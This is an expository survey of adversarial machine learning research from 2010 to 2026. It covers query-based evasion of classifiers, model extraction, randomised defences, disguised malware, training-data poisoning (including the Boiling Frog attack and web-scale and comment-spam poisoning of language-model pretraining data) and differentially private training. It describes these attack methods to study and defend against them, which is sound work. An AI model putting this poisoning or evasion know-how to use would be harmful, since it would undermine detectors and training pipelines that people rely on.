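This question has been partly answered. For a convex passing set, Yin Tat Lee, Aaron Sidford and Santosh Vempala (2018) reduced the number of queries from about D⁵ to about D² in *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles*. With 1,000 features, that is a million instead of a million billion, before constants and logarithms. *Geometric Algorithms and Combinatorial Optimization* (1988), a textbook by Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver, had already described a strategy without randomness, which Nelson and colleagues later asked for. It requires the attacker to know a point well inside the passing set, not just any point in it, but a spammer with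 a few ordinary emails may well have one.

### Classifiers with more complicated boundaries

Most modern classifiers are not convex-inducing, so the next question was whether any larger or different family is searchable. The only example known in 2010 was linear classifiers with words as features, which Lowd and Meek had shown to be searchable.

Stevens and Lowd (2013), in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*, a paper for that year's AISec workshop, considered filters that combine several linear rules, for instance by blocking a message if any rule flags it. They proved that evading such a filter can take exponentially many queries when features are either present or absent. But if no two rules use the same feature, an attacker can evade the filter efficiently by adapting the method for a single linear classifier. Splitting the vocabulary among several small rules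 therefore gives much less protection than using rules that overlap.

This answers the question with a yes, though not every family is searchable. Lowd and Meek had already given an example where searching is impractical, a filter that passes exactly two messages. The attacker knows one and is looking for the other, which they would rather send. Every wrong guess returns the same answer, "blocked", so with 50 words to include or leave out, the attacker may have to try about 10¹⁵ messages.

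Nelson and colleagues asked specifically about support vector machines (SVMs), which were then among the most popular classifiers. An SVM separates the classes with a linear rule, but a function called a kernel can first map the inputs into a space with many more dimensions, which makes the rule curved in the original space. The attacker's costs apply to the original features, so methods for linear classifiers do not carry over directly. The question is partly answered. With a quadratic kernel, the boundary may enclose a convex set, such as an ellipsoid, and the companion paper's methods then apply. The widely used Gaussian kernel can produce many separate regions, including small pockets of passing inputs that a search may miss. Attackers can often make a good copy of such an SVM from its classifications, but this does not guarantee that they will find a near-optimal input.

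The next question was what makes some non-convex sets harder to search than others. Nelson and colleagues suspected that even a set in one piece could be hard to search if its boundary has many dents, because a search would get stuck in one dent and miss a deeper one. They thought sets in several pieces were impossible to search efficiently unless the attacker can exploit some structure, since a tiny passing region could lie right beside the ideal message.

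In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Głuch and Urbanke studied how many queries an attacker needs to do about as well as someone who knows the classifier completely. They proved a lower bound based on the entropy of the decision boundary, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The intuition is that a yes or no carries at most one bit of information. If training could have produced any of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely boundaries, and each required a different attack, the attacker would need around 100 answers to tell them apart. They used the bound to prove security guarantees for two classical learning algorithms on two artificial tasks. But unpredictability depends on how the classifier was produced, and a boundary with a complicated shape can be perfectly predictable. The question about shape is open in the sense that no general criterion is established, though a proof on so specialised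 a subject could easily go unnoticed.

Attacks have succeeded without such a criterion. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2018), by Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge, describes a way to fool neural networks that classify pictures, using only the networks' final decisions. The attack starts with a picture that the network already puts in the wrong class and moves it towards the original picture in small random steps, undoing any step that makes the network classify it correctly. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2020), by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright, needs far fewer queries. It finds the boundary between classes by binary search, as Lowd and Meek did, then submits random variations of the picture at that point to estimate which way the boundary faces.

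Both attacks can minimise straight-line distance. The companion paper proved that near-optimal evasion under this measure can take exponentially many queries, but the proof concerns the worst-case classifier and an attacker who must come close to the minimum. An attacker who only wants a change too small for people to notice does not need to know whether a smaller one exists.

### When copying is as easy as evading

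An attacker who has reconstructed a classifier's whole boundary can find the best evasion without further queries. Nelson and colleagues knew that reconstruction takes no more queries than evasion for linear classifiers, but that it takes exponentially more for convex-inducing classifiers in general. They asked for which classes in between the two tasks are equally hard.

One candidate was the method in *The Precision of Query Points as a Resource* (2000), which identifies a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, exactly from queries alone. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of sides and corners, provided the corners are easy to list. But with 1,000 features, a shape can have far too many corners for this to be practical. A cube in 1,000 dimensions has only 2,000 sides but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners.

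Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, gave a much more general answer. They concluded that any classifier a defender can learn efficiently is also easy to reverse engineer. The defender had to learn the classifier from a reasonable number of examples, so an attacker can collect the classifier's answers and learn it in the same way. The attacker's task is even easier, because the defender's examples may not fit any rule in the class, whereas the classifier's answers fit one perfectly.

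This copy is accurate on inputs like those the attacker trained it on. A spam filter and its copy may agree on 99.9% of ordinary mail and still disagree on almost every advertisement containing thirty innocent words, because such advertisements are rare in ordinary mail. Near-optimal evasion depends on these unusual inputs, so the result answers a slightly different question from the one in the position paper.

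*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Nicholas Carlini, Jorge Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that recovers a classifier's parameters, and therefore its behaviour on every input. The attack applies to networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, where one of the units switches on or off. Carlini and colleagues followed the boundary and measured its creases to recover nearly a million parameters of a picture classifier with 832 units, using only its final decisions. The number of queries and the computing time are both polynomial. The method works only if the units have effects that queries can detect, so it does not contradict the hopeless cases above.

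An attacker with a perfect copy of the classifier must still compute how to evade it. According to *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), attacking a ReLU network is NP-hard in general, even for someone who knows all of it. Under the 2010 definition, which counts only queries, the problem is solved once the attacker has the copy. In practice, approximate attacks on known networks work well, so the remaining difficulty seldom protects anyone. Researchers have partly answered the question. They have found several classes of classifiers that can be copied with a polynomial number of queries, but have not described all such classes or shown where copying is exactly as hard as evasion.

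### Attackers who know or see more

The attacker in the original problem starts with two messages and a guess about the type of rule. Nelson and colleagues asked how much it would help to also have data, which could be some of the defender's training data, other data from the same source, or data from a slightly different source. An attacker can use such data to train and study a substitute classifier. The researchers suggested proving that the minimal adversarial costs of the substitute and the real classifier are close, so that the attacker could start the search at the right cost.

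Substitutes turned out to be very useful, as in the attack by Papernot and colleagues on MetaMind's classifier. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), Ambra Demontis, Marco Melis and colleagues studied when attacks developed on a substitute also work on the target. They found that it depends on how vulnerable the target itself is and how complex the substitute is. Simpler substitutes often gave better results, because complex ones have quirks of their own, and attacks that exploit those quirks fail on other models.

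Fnu Suya, Jianfeng Chi, David Evans and Yuan Tian (2020) combined substitute models with queries in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. They first looked for inputs that fool the attacker's own models. Inputs that don't fool the target are still good starting points for a search that queries it, and starting from them reduces the number of queries needed.

The bound that Nelson and colleagues hoped for cannot hold without further assumptions. Two filters may agree on all but one in a million ordinary messages, but if only one of them has a small gap right beside the attacker's ideal message, their minimal adversarial costs differ enormously. The question is partly answered, because there are good methods but no general guarantee.

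Another question was what happens if the classifier returns more than its verdict. If a linear classifier also returns its score, each query gives the attacker one equation in the unknown weights and constant. There are D weights and one constant, so, as Nelson and colleagues pointed out, D + 1 suitable queries determine the whole classifier (1,001 queries for a filter with 1,000 words).

Six years later, commercial services were returning this kind of information to their users. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr, Fan Zhang and colleagues used the confidence values that Amazon's machine learning service returned with each answer to copy one of its classifiers almost perfectly with fewer than 1,500 queries. Companies can round or withhold these values so that copying takes more queries. For ReLU networks, however, the attack by Carlini and colleagues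 needs only a polynomial number of queries even when the values are withheld.

An explanation can reveal even more than a score. Some systems tell rejected loan applicants the smallest change to their application that would have led to approval. For someone who wants to cheat the system while changing as little as possible, this solves the near-optimal evasion problem in a single query. The question is partly answered. The effect of scores on linear classifiers is settled, and there are strong results for networks, but no theory covers every kind of feedback.

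### Classifiers that answer at random

Biggio and colleagues had proposed hiding a filter's boundary by choosing it at random. Nelson and colleagues asked how much harder this makes evasion. They first had to change the definition of the minimal cost, because the same message may now pass on one attempt and fail on the next. They suggested adding a penalty for the risk of failure, so that the attacker minimises

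A(x) + λ · P(the filter blocks x)

(The paper prints the probability that x passes, evidently by mistake, since this would penalise success.) Suppose one disguise costs 10 and passes half the time, and another costs 20 and always passes. If λ is 30, the first comes to 10 + 30 × 0.5 = 25 and the second to 20, so the attacker prefers the second. If λ is 10, the first comes to 15 and the second is still 20, so the attacker prefers the first.

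Plain noise gives little protection. Suppose a filter flips one answer in ten, independently each time. An attacker can submit every query 45 times and take the majority answer. In a search of 14,000 queries, the probability that any majority is wrong is then below 1%. Using 45 times as many queries is inconvenient, but it is far from exponential growth. At least some families of randomised classifiers are therefore searchable. Repetition does not help if the filter always gives the same answer to the same input, but such a filter is just an ordinary classifier with an irregular boundary.

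Switching between different classifiers works better. Vorobeychik and Li considered a defender who uses one classifier with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. If the two disagree on a share Δ of all inputs, the attacker's best copy has an error rate of

Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

If the defender uses a fair coin to choose between two filters that disagree on 6% of mail, the attacker's copy is wrong 3% of the time, however much data the attacker collects. The defender can raise this error rate only by using filters that disagree more, and two very accurate filters cannot disagree much.

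The defender therefore has to weigh the attacker's errors against the filter's own. Vorobeychik and Li found that the best policy in their basic model is nearly always either to use the better filter every time or to choose between the two filters with a fair coin. Suppose the filters have error rates of 3% and 5%, and the defender cares equally about keeping the filter's errors low and the attacker's high. Moving from the better filter alone to a fair coin raises the filter's error rate by one percentage point and the attacker's by three, so the defender should toss the coin. A defender who cared more than three times as much about the filter's errors as about the attacker's should use the better filter every time. A mixture such as 80 to 20 is never better than both of these policies. In tests on email, randomising hindered the attacker when the defender had little training data, but the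 advantage faded with more data because the two filters became more alike.

Attacks on randomised classifiers have also improved. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, argue that earlier attacks did not suit mixtures of classifiers and so could make a mixture look safer than it was. An input that fools one member may not fool another, and a good attack should fool as many as possible at once. Their attack has guarantees for mixtures of two-class linear classifiers. The question is still only partly answered, because the attack is designed for an attacker who knows the classifiers in the mixture and does not settle how many queries an attacker without that knowledge would need.

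### From features back to real messages and programs

All these methods assume that an attacker can query any combination of feature values. But real filters receive emails and programs and compute the features from them. A search may therefore require a program that cannot exist, such as one with 3.7 network connections or one that reads from a file twice without ever opening it. Nelson and colleagues asked how an attacker can construct a real object with the desired features, and whether search methods still work if the attacker can only build an approximate match.

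Weilin Xu, Yanjun Qi and David Evans (2016) avoided the difficulty in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* by changing files directly, rather than computing an ideal set of features and looking for a matching file. They started with PDF files that contained working attacks and repeatedly inserted, deleted or replaced parts at random, taking the new parts from harmless files. They opened each variant in an isolated test computer to see if the attack still worked, and kept the working variants that the classifier scored as more harmless. For each of two classifiers, they found working variants of all 500 malicious files that evaded detection. The attack used the classifiers' scores but did not require knowing which features they used.

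Fabio Pierazzi, Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) set out a general theory of problem-space attacks in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They described an attack by the changes the attacker can make, what the object must still do afterwards, how plausible it must look and which of the defender's clean-up steps it must survive. They also accounted for side effects. To add one harmless feature to an Android app, an attacker has to copy code that contains it, and that code brings in other features, some of which may look suspicious. Their attack takes pieces of code from harmless apps and picks those whose overall effect helps the malicious app evade detection. It produced thousands of disguised malicious apps, in a few minutes each on average, and also defeated a version of the detector designed to resist evasion.

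Most attackers now search among real objects, such as programs, from the start instead of trying to invert the mapping from objects to features. Researchers now ask which changes keep an object working and how much effort they take. The proofs about how many queries an attacker needs do not carry over to this search, because an attacker who can make only certain changes may be unable to reach the input that a proof relies on. A designer can benefit by using features that an attacker cannot alter without breaking the program.

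### Classifiers that learn from the attacker's queries

The last of the ten questions is about a classifier that retrains on the queries it receives. Nelson and colleagues asked whether and how fast it will eventually learn the true boundary, or whether an attacker can mislead and evade it at the same time. The answer depends on who labels the queries. If the defender treats everything from the attacker as hostile, the attacker can poison the classifier by sending harmless inputs.

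If the labels are correct, an old argument from online learning shows that the number of mistakes can be limited. Suppose the defender considers a million possible rules, one of which is always right, and classifies each input by a majority vote among the rules that have made no mistake so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong too, and the defender discards them. A million can be halved fewer than 20 times before less than one rule is left, so the classifier makes fewer than 20 mistakes, including both successful evasions and false positives, whatever the attacker does.

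Głuch and Urbanke proved a related result in a second 2021 paper. A learner that keeps receiving counterexamples to its current rule can reach a given accuracy with exponentially fewer examples than the standard bound requires for a learner that gets all its examples at the start. Each evasion that somebody notices and reports is such a counterexample, so it also helps train the classifier.

The guarantee is weaker under realistic conditions. A linear classifier with real-valued features has infinitely many possible boundaries, so an attacker can cause mistakes indefinitely by placing each new input a little closer to the true boundary. The number of mistakes is limited only if a gap containing no inputs separates the two classes. In practice, there is usually no rule that classifies every input correctly, and many evasions go unreported. The question is therefore only partly answered, for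 a defender who learns the correct label after every mistake. Retraining when an attacker also influences the labels is a poisoning problem, which the Berkeley group returned to in 2011.

A defender can also use the queries without learning from them. Searches like those above submit many nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users seldom do, so several systems record recent queries and reject any new one that is too similar to an earlier one. For a while this stopped the best attacks. Ryan Feng, Ashish Hooda and colleagues (2023) then showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* that an attacker can use the first few queries to find out how similar two inputs can be without being rejected, then make the remaining queries different enough to get through. On several image datasets, this raised the success rate of existing attacks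 from almost zero to almost 100%.

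## The 2011 paper "Adversarial Machine Learning": retraining and privacy

The last question on the 2010 list, about classifiers that retrain while an opponent feeds them data, became a main subject of the Berkeley group's next paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). The 16-page paper, by Ling Huang, Anthony Joseph, Blaine Nelson, Benjamin Rubinstein and Doug Tygar, began as a talk Tygar gave at AISec in October 2010 on SecML, the Berkeley project behind the attacks on SpamBayes and the work on evasion. Much of the same work had gone into a doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010). Tygar (2011) also wrote a three-page introduction to the subject for IEEE Internet Computing.

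Huang and colleagues defined adversarial machine learning as "the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent", which included both designing algorithms that resist attack and finding out what attackers can and cannot do. They considered broken stationarity the central problem, because an attacker with some control over the training data or the later inputs can easily make the two differ.

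"Adversarial Machine Learning" also distinguishes two limits on an attacker. A spammer can write any message, but only a limited number of them, so the number of messages is a sensible measure of the attack. Someone who sends junk traffic through a network can alter every data point, but each one only a little, because each data point is the total traffic in some period, most of which comes from other people.

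### Poisoning a traffic detector week by week

The group took its example of the second kind of attacker from *Antidote*, in which Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a detector for Abilene, an American research network. The detector measured traffic on 54 links and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few directions account for most ordinary variation. The detector treated these as normal and raised an alarm when a measurement lay too far from them.

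An attacker who plans to flood one route through the network can prepare by sending varying amounts of junk traffic, called chaff, along it. PCA treats the directions in which traffic varies most as normal, so the chaff tilts those directions towards that route. If the flood shifts the measurements by 100 units at right angles to the normal directions, the detector measures a deviation of 100. If chaff has reduced the angle to 30 degrees, the deviation is 50, and at 10 degrees it is 17, which may be too small to trigger an alarm.

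Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. An attacker who could see only the traffic at the point where the chaff entered the network raised the miss rate to 28% in one week by adding chaff that increased the average traffic on the links by 10%.

The attack is stronger when the attacker adds chaff gradually over several weeks. The detector is retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, minus whatever the old detector flagged. It would flag a sudden large amount of chaff, which would then be left out of the training data. The attacker therefore starts with a small amount and multiplies it by a fixed factor each week. Because each new detector has been trained on the previous week's chaff, it fails to flag much of the next, slightly larger amount, which then enters the training data. The researchers called this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog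 in slowly heated water.

They multiplied the dose each week by 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 or 1.15. At 1.15 the dose doubles in five weeks, and after twenty it is 16 times its original size, compared with growth of only 22% at 1.01. At 1.05 and 1.15, the detector missed far more floods within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice.

This detector learns from only one week of traffic. Keeping all its data would make it harder to manipulate, because the effort needed to shift its mean would grow exponentially with distance. But old data also slow the detector's adjustment to legitimate change. Suppose traffic on a link has averaged 100 units for two years and then doubles permanently because a university has opened a new data centre. After one week, a detector that averages only the latest week has a mean of 200, while one that averages all its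 data has a mean of 101 and needs another two years to reach 150. In the meantime, the second detector either raises false alarms or needs a threshold so high that it misses real attacks.

Even when all old data is discarded, each round of training still depends on the last, because the old detector determines which data the new one is trained on. Users also influence the training data. Huang and colleagues pointed out that people who find an attack message among their normal mail will mark it as spam, and so train the filter on it, but are less likely to notice a legitimate message in the spam folder. Retraining can also protect a classifier by making an attacker's knowledge of it obsolete. The researchers thought retraining was perhaps the most desirable and least understood part of learning against an opponent, and called secure retraining in general an open issue.

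### Rejecting harmful training data

One possible safeguard was RONI, the group's test of how each new message affected the filter. It rejected every dictionary attack message, each of which changed the error rate by more than five standard deviations from the median.

The rejections also affected the filter's ordinary performance. Without RONI, a filter trained on 1,000 messages correctly classified 98% of legitimate mail and 80% of spam. Training without the messages that RONI rejected changed these figures to 95% and 87%. For someone who receives 1,000 messages of each kind, that means 30 more mistakes on legitimate mail and 70 fewer on spam. This reduces total errors by 40, but many people would accept the extra spam to avoid losing legitimate mail.

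On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested adding RONI to guard against the less targeted form of the attack. Van Gasse replied in *interesting paper* (2008) that training the filter by hand already involved something similar, "just intuitively".

Mason's qualification was right, because RONI fails against the focused attack, whose target has not yet arrived. RONI is also poorly suited to stopping a Boiling Frog attack, because a single small addition of chaff does little measurable harm and RONI needs examples with known labels, which the traffic detector did not have.

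For that detector, the group changed the learning method instead. Ordinary PCA finds directions with a large variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. Their replacement, also called Antidote, uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.4 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 36, while the median absolute deviation is still 1. Antidote substantially reduced the effect of the chaff, although a median protects only as long as most of the data are untampered.

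Later detectors that use neural networks may be harder to poison gradually with a "boiling frog" attack. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied detectors that retrain on data from industrial control systems. Their poisoning worked only for a few types and sizes of attack.

### Retraining on the web

Developers of language and image models now face the retraining problem on a much larger scale, because they repeatedly collect text and pictures from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how attackers can exploit the gaps between one collection and the next.

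One way to poison a collection of pictures is to buy expired web addresses and replace the pictures there, as in the $60 attack on LAION-400M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the pictures in each of ten collections. Older collections were easier to poison because more of their addresses had expired.

Another attack exploits the copies that Wikipedia regularly makes of its articles. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will probably not be in the copy. But Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, and an attacker could work out to the minute when it would copy a particular article. A false edit made just before then stays in the copy even if an editor immediately removes it from the live page.

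Both attacks have fairly simple remedies. A collection's maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Six of the ten collections adopted this check. The check involves the same compromise as keeping all past data, since it also rejects a picture that its owner has only resized. Wikipedia could copy articles in a random order, or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to check them.

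Hashes cannot help with pages that nobody has collected before. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in a model's training data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters, which gives a combined rate of 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the number that was enough in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, would therefore have to post on about 190,000 pages. That is a lot of spam, but it is feasible with automated posting. Graf and colleagues simulated the posting to avoid harming real websites, whose defences against bots might stop many of the comments. They suggest comparing copies of a page from different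 dates and treating new comments with more suspicion, which uses old data as a check without requiring training on all of it.

Defences with a provable guarantee don't solve repeated retraining, because the guarantee usually holds only up to a certain total number of hostile examples. Suppose a group of filters can withstand 119 hostile messages and an attacker gets ten into the training data each week. If the provider keeps all its mail, the guarantee fails in the twelfth week. If it discards mail after eight weeks, it never has more than 80 hostile messages, but it also has less legitimate mail to learn from.

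Secure retraining is still an open problem. Huang and colleagues knew that Kloft and Laskov had worked out what an attacker can do to a moving mean, but they called the general task unsolved. Nobody has since found a method that lets a large model keep learning from the open web with a useful limit on what an attacker can achieve over time.

### What a fixed number of queries is worth

Huang and colleagues also reconsidered near-optimal evasion, the subject of their 2010 list, in which an attacker searches for a disguise close to the best possible. The theory sets how good the disguise must be and counts the queries needed to find it. They argued that real attackers are more likely to have a limited number of queries and to stop at the first disguise that is good enough. With hundreds of thousands of words as features, even one query per feature may be too many. They asked how good a disguise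 an attacker can find with a fixed number of queries, what each query is worth, and which strategy is best.

The answer is easy if the attacker can change only one feature. For costs between 1 and 1,024, the binary search from the 2010 work guarantees the following:

| Queries | Cost of the best disguise found, as a multiple of the minimum, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 5.7 |
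| 3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.06 |

The first few queries help the attacker by far the most. Blocking an account after a hundred queries would therefore achieve nothing here, though the same limit could seriously hinder an attacker who has to search thousands of features.

Researchers who attack image classifiers now commonly measure their methods this way. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, for instance, reported how close HopSkipJumpAttack gets to the original picture after a given number of queries. Such measurements show which known strategy works best against a particular classifier, but not whether a better one exists.

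"Adversarial Machine Learning" mentioned two possible defences, randomising the classifier and sending misleading answers to suspicious queries. It added that "no proven defense against evasion has thus far been proposed". Researchers have since proven that some defences work, but only against attackers who stay within narrow limits.

### What a model reveals about its training data

The Berkeley classification of 2006 included two kinds of damage, missed attacks and a system made unusable. The 2011 paper added a third, the loss of privacy. An attacker may probe a finished classifier to learn about the people in its training data, or insert training examples that make it reveal more about the other people in the data. Secure multiparty computation does not prevent this, because it hides the data only during training, and the finished classifier may still reveal information about those people.

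Huang and colleagues adopted a definition by Cynthia Dwork, differential privacy. Let M be a procedure that computes an answer from a database with some randomness, and let D₁ and D₂ be any two databases that differ in one row. M is ε-differentially private if, for every possible answer t,

log [ P(M(D₁) = t) / P(M(D₂) = t) ] ≤ ε

The answer can be a single number or all the weights of a classifier. If ε is small, changing one person's row barely changes the probability of any answer, so the answer reveals little about that person.

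Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease. The true number is 41 if a patient called Ann has it and 40 if she does not. Before publishing, the hospital adds a random whole number, which is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on. The hospital then publishes "41" with probability 1/3 if Ann has the disease and 1/6 if she does not. The two probabilities also differ by a factor of two for every other answer, so ε is log 2, or about 0.69. Someone who knows all the other records and thinks Ann is as likely to have the disease as not can become at most two-thirds sure that she has it.

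The published number is off by only 1.3 on average, which hardly matters if the hospital has thousands of patients. But each further answer weakens Ann's privacy. If the hospital answers the same question ten times with fresh noise, the factor can grow to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves her almost no protection.

Rubinstein and Huang, with Peter Bartlett and Nina Taft, had applied the definition to support vector machines by adding noise to the weights of the trained classifier. They also proved a limit on how closely any private method can match the ordinary classifier. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had found a similar limit in 2003. If a database of n yes-or-no records answers questions about sums of records with noise much smaller than √n, an attacker can reconstruct nearly all of it. For 10,000 records, the answers must be off by something like 100 to prevent this.

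"Adversarial Machine Learning" left three problems open: developing practical learning algorithms that preserve privacy, better understanding how much accuracy is lost by doing so, and explaining more fully how privacy relates to other parts of learning theory, including the question of what can be learned at all.

Theorists have made the most progress on the last of these. *Private and Online Learnability Are Equivalent* (2022), by Noga Alon, Mark Bun and colleagues, showed that, under a slightly relaxed definition of privacy, a class of rules can be learned privately exactly when an online learner can learn it with a limited number of mistakes. Some very simple rules fail this test, such as a filter that blocks every score above some threshold. It is easy to learn without a privacy requirement, but if the threshold can be any real number, no private method can learn it from a limited number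 of examples.

### Private training of language models

The standard practical algorithm works out how each training example would change the model's parameters, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, adds up the changes for a large batch of examples, and adds random noise to the sum before updating the model. This limits how much any single example can influence the model.

In 2025, Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest model with public weights trained privately from the start. Its ε is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so one sequence can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and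 checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without this protection had memorised some.

The guarantee covers sequences, not people or facts. The training data could contain the same document up to seven times, and for seven copies the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. For 250 sequences the factor is e⁵⁰⁰, so private training gives no useful guarantee against the poisoning attack with 250 documents, though it does limit the influence of each document.

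Private training also needs enormous batches. VaultGemma's batches had about 518,000 sequences. The noise in each parameter was 0.61 times the largest change that one example could make to the whole model, and over a billion parameters it added up to about 19,400 times that change. If all the examples in a batch changed the model in the same direction, their combined effect would be 27 times as large as the noise. In a batch of 1,000 examples, the same noise would be 19 times as large as the strongest possible signal. Google Research's announcement of the model, *VaultGemma*, also mentions less stable training and higher computing costs.

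The loss of accuracy was large. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11%, while Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 40%. GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019, scored 6%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, VaultGemma scored 39%, Gemma 3 61% and GPT-2 48%. VaultGemma's developers concluded that private training in 2025 produced models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had newer training methods, so privacy may not account for the whole difference between it and VaultGemma.

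Part of the loss is unavoidable, because a model that learns little from any single document will not learn a fact that only one document contains. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models tend to replace such facts with false ones rather than leave them out. They trained an older model further on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products newer than the model's original training, and asked it to write about these products. After ordinary training, 37.7% of its claims were correct. With private training, 33.8% were correct at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, while the original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but at ε = 8 the model seems to have learned almost nothing about the products. An ε of 8 is already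 a weak guarantee, since it allows a factor of nearly 3,000.

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports similar trouble with preference tuning, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. At ε = 16, a three-billion-parameter model ranked the preferred answer higher in 55% of cases, compared with 64% after ordinary tuning and 50% for guessing. Private tuning also took six times as long.

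Developers also have to choose which data to protect. If they train privately only in the later stages, the model may already have memorised personal details from the web. Private pretraining may likewise leave later training data unprotected. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of small models for teams that respond to computer break-ins, tested VaultGemma with secrets planted in the data for its further training and found that its private pretraining did not protect them. Replacing names and other identifying details before training takes fewer resources and protects against some leaks, but it offers no mathematical guarantee.

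VaultGemma was still Google's main example of differential privacy in June 2026, when Sinha (2026) presented it in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* as proof that the method works at production scale. The talk was about further training on a company's own data, where there is less to protect and the model can learn its general knowledge without noise.

The problem of making practical learning private is partly solved. Developers can now privately train a model with a billion parameters, far more than anyone could in 2011, but the leading models of 2026 are much larger, and training one this way would probably cause a serious loss of factual knowledge. Researchers also partly understand how much privacy reduces a model's performance. Before training VaultGemma, its developers predicted to within 1% how well it would predict text, but they had no comparable way to predict which facts it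 would get wrong.

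## The Dagstuhl seminar of 2012 and its manifesto

From 9 to 14 September 2012, five weeks before that year's AISec workshop, 29 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl to review the state of the field. The meeting was officially Perspectives Workshop 12371, "Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security". Joseph and Tygar, who had co-written "Adversarial Machine Learning", organised it with Laskov and with Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari. Nelson, who had moved from Berkeley to Laskov's university in Tübingen, coordinated it.

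The centre's own page, Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, lists these participants:

| Country | Participants |
|---|---|
| Germany (10) | Pavel Laskov, Blaine Nelson, Nedim Srndic (Tübingen); Felix Freiling, Viviane Zwanger (Erlangen-Nürnberg); Christian Bockermann (Dortmund); Konrad Rieck (Göttingen); Tobias Scheffer (Potsdam); Michael Brückner (SoundCloud); Robert Krawczyk (BSI, the federal office for information security) |
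| United States (9) | Anthony Joseph, Galina Schwartz, Doug Tygar (Berkeley); Alvaro Cárdenas (Texas at Dallas); Rachel Greenstadt (Drexel); Richard Lippmann (MIT Lincoln Laboratory); Daniel Lowd (Oregon); Nathan Ratliff (Google); Benjamin Rubinstein (Microsoft) |
| Italy (4) | Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera, Giorgio Giacinto, Fabio Roli (Cagliari) |
| Switzerland (2) | Christos Dimitrakakis, Aikaterini Mitrokotsa (EPFL, Lausanne) |
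| Elsewhere (4) | Patrick Chan (South China University of Technology); Sasa Mrdovic (Sarajevo); Massimiliano Raciti (Linköping); Radu State (Luxembourg) |

Many of the participants had run the earlier meetings or were about to chair that year's AISec. The seminar spent much of its time on why people who ran security systems distrusted machine learning, but few such people attended, since only four participants worked for a company or a government agency.

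The workshop's report, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 12371)* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013), lists ten subjects for the 22 invited talks. Five were familiar from the earlier meetings: adversarial learning, game theory, privacy, measures of security, and data sanitisation (removing hostile examples before training). The others were digital forensics, authorship identification, the detection of malicious advertisements, learning as a tool for attackers, and collective classification, which classifies linked items such as web pages together. Participants also split into three working groups, on how security practitioners used learning, on secure learning, and on where else people might need secure learning.

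### The list of problems

Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) also wrote a 30-page manifesto with the same title. Its abstract names three kinds of open problem: traditional security tasks such as detecting attacks and analysing malicious software, methods for secure learning, above all formal ones with provable guarantees, and applications outside computer security. The centre's summary of the discussions is more specific about what participants thought was missing. Together, the two give this list:

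- better detection of attacks and analysis of malicious software
- learning methods that practitioners can understand and trust
- a role for human operators in guiding a learner and checking its results
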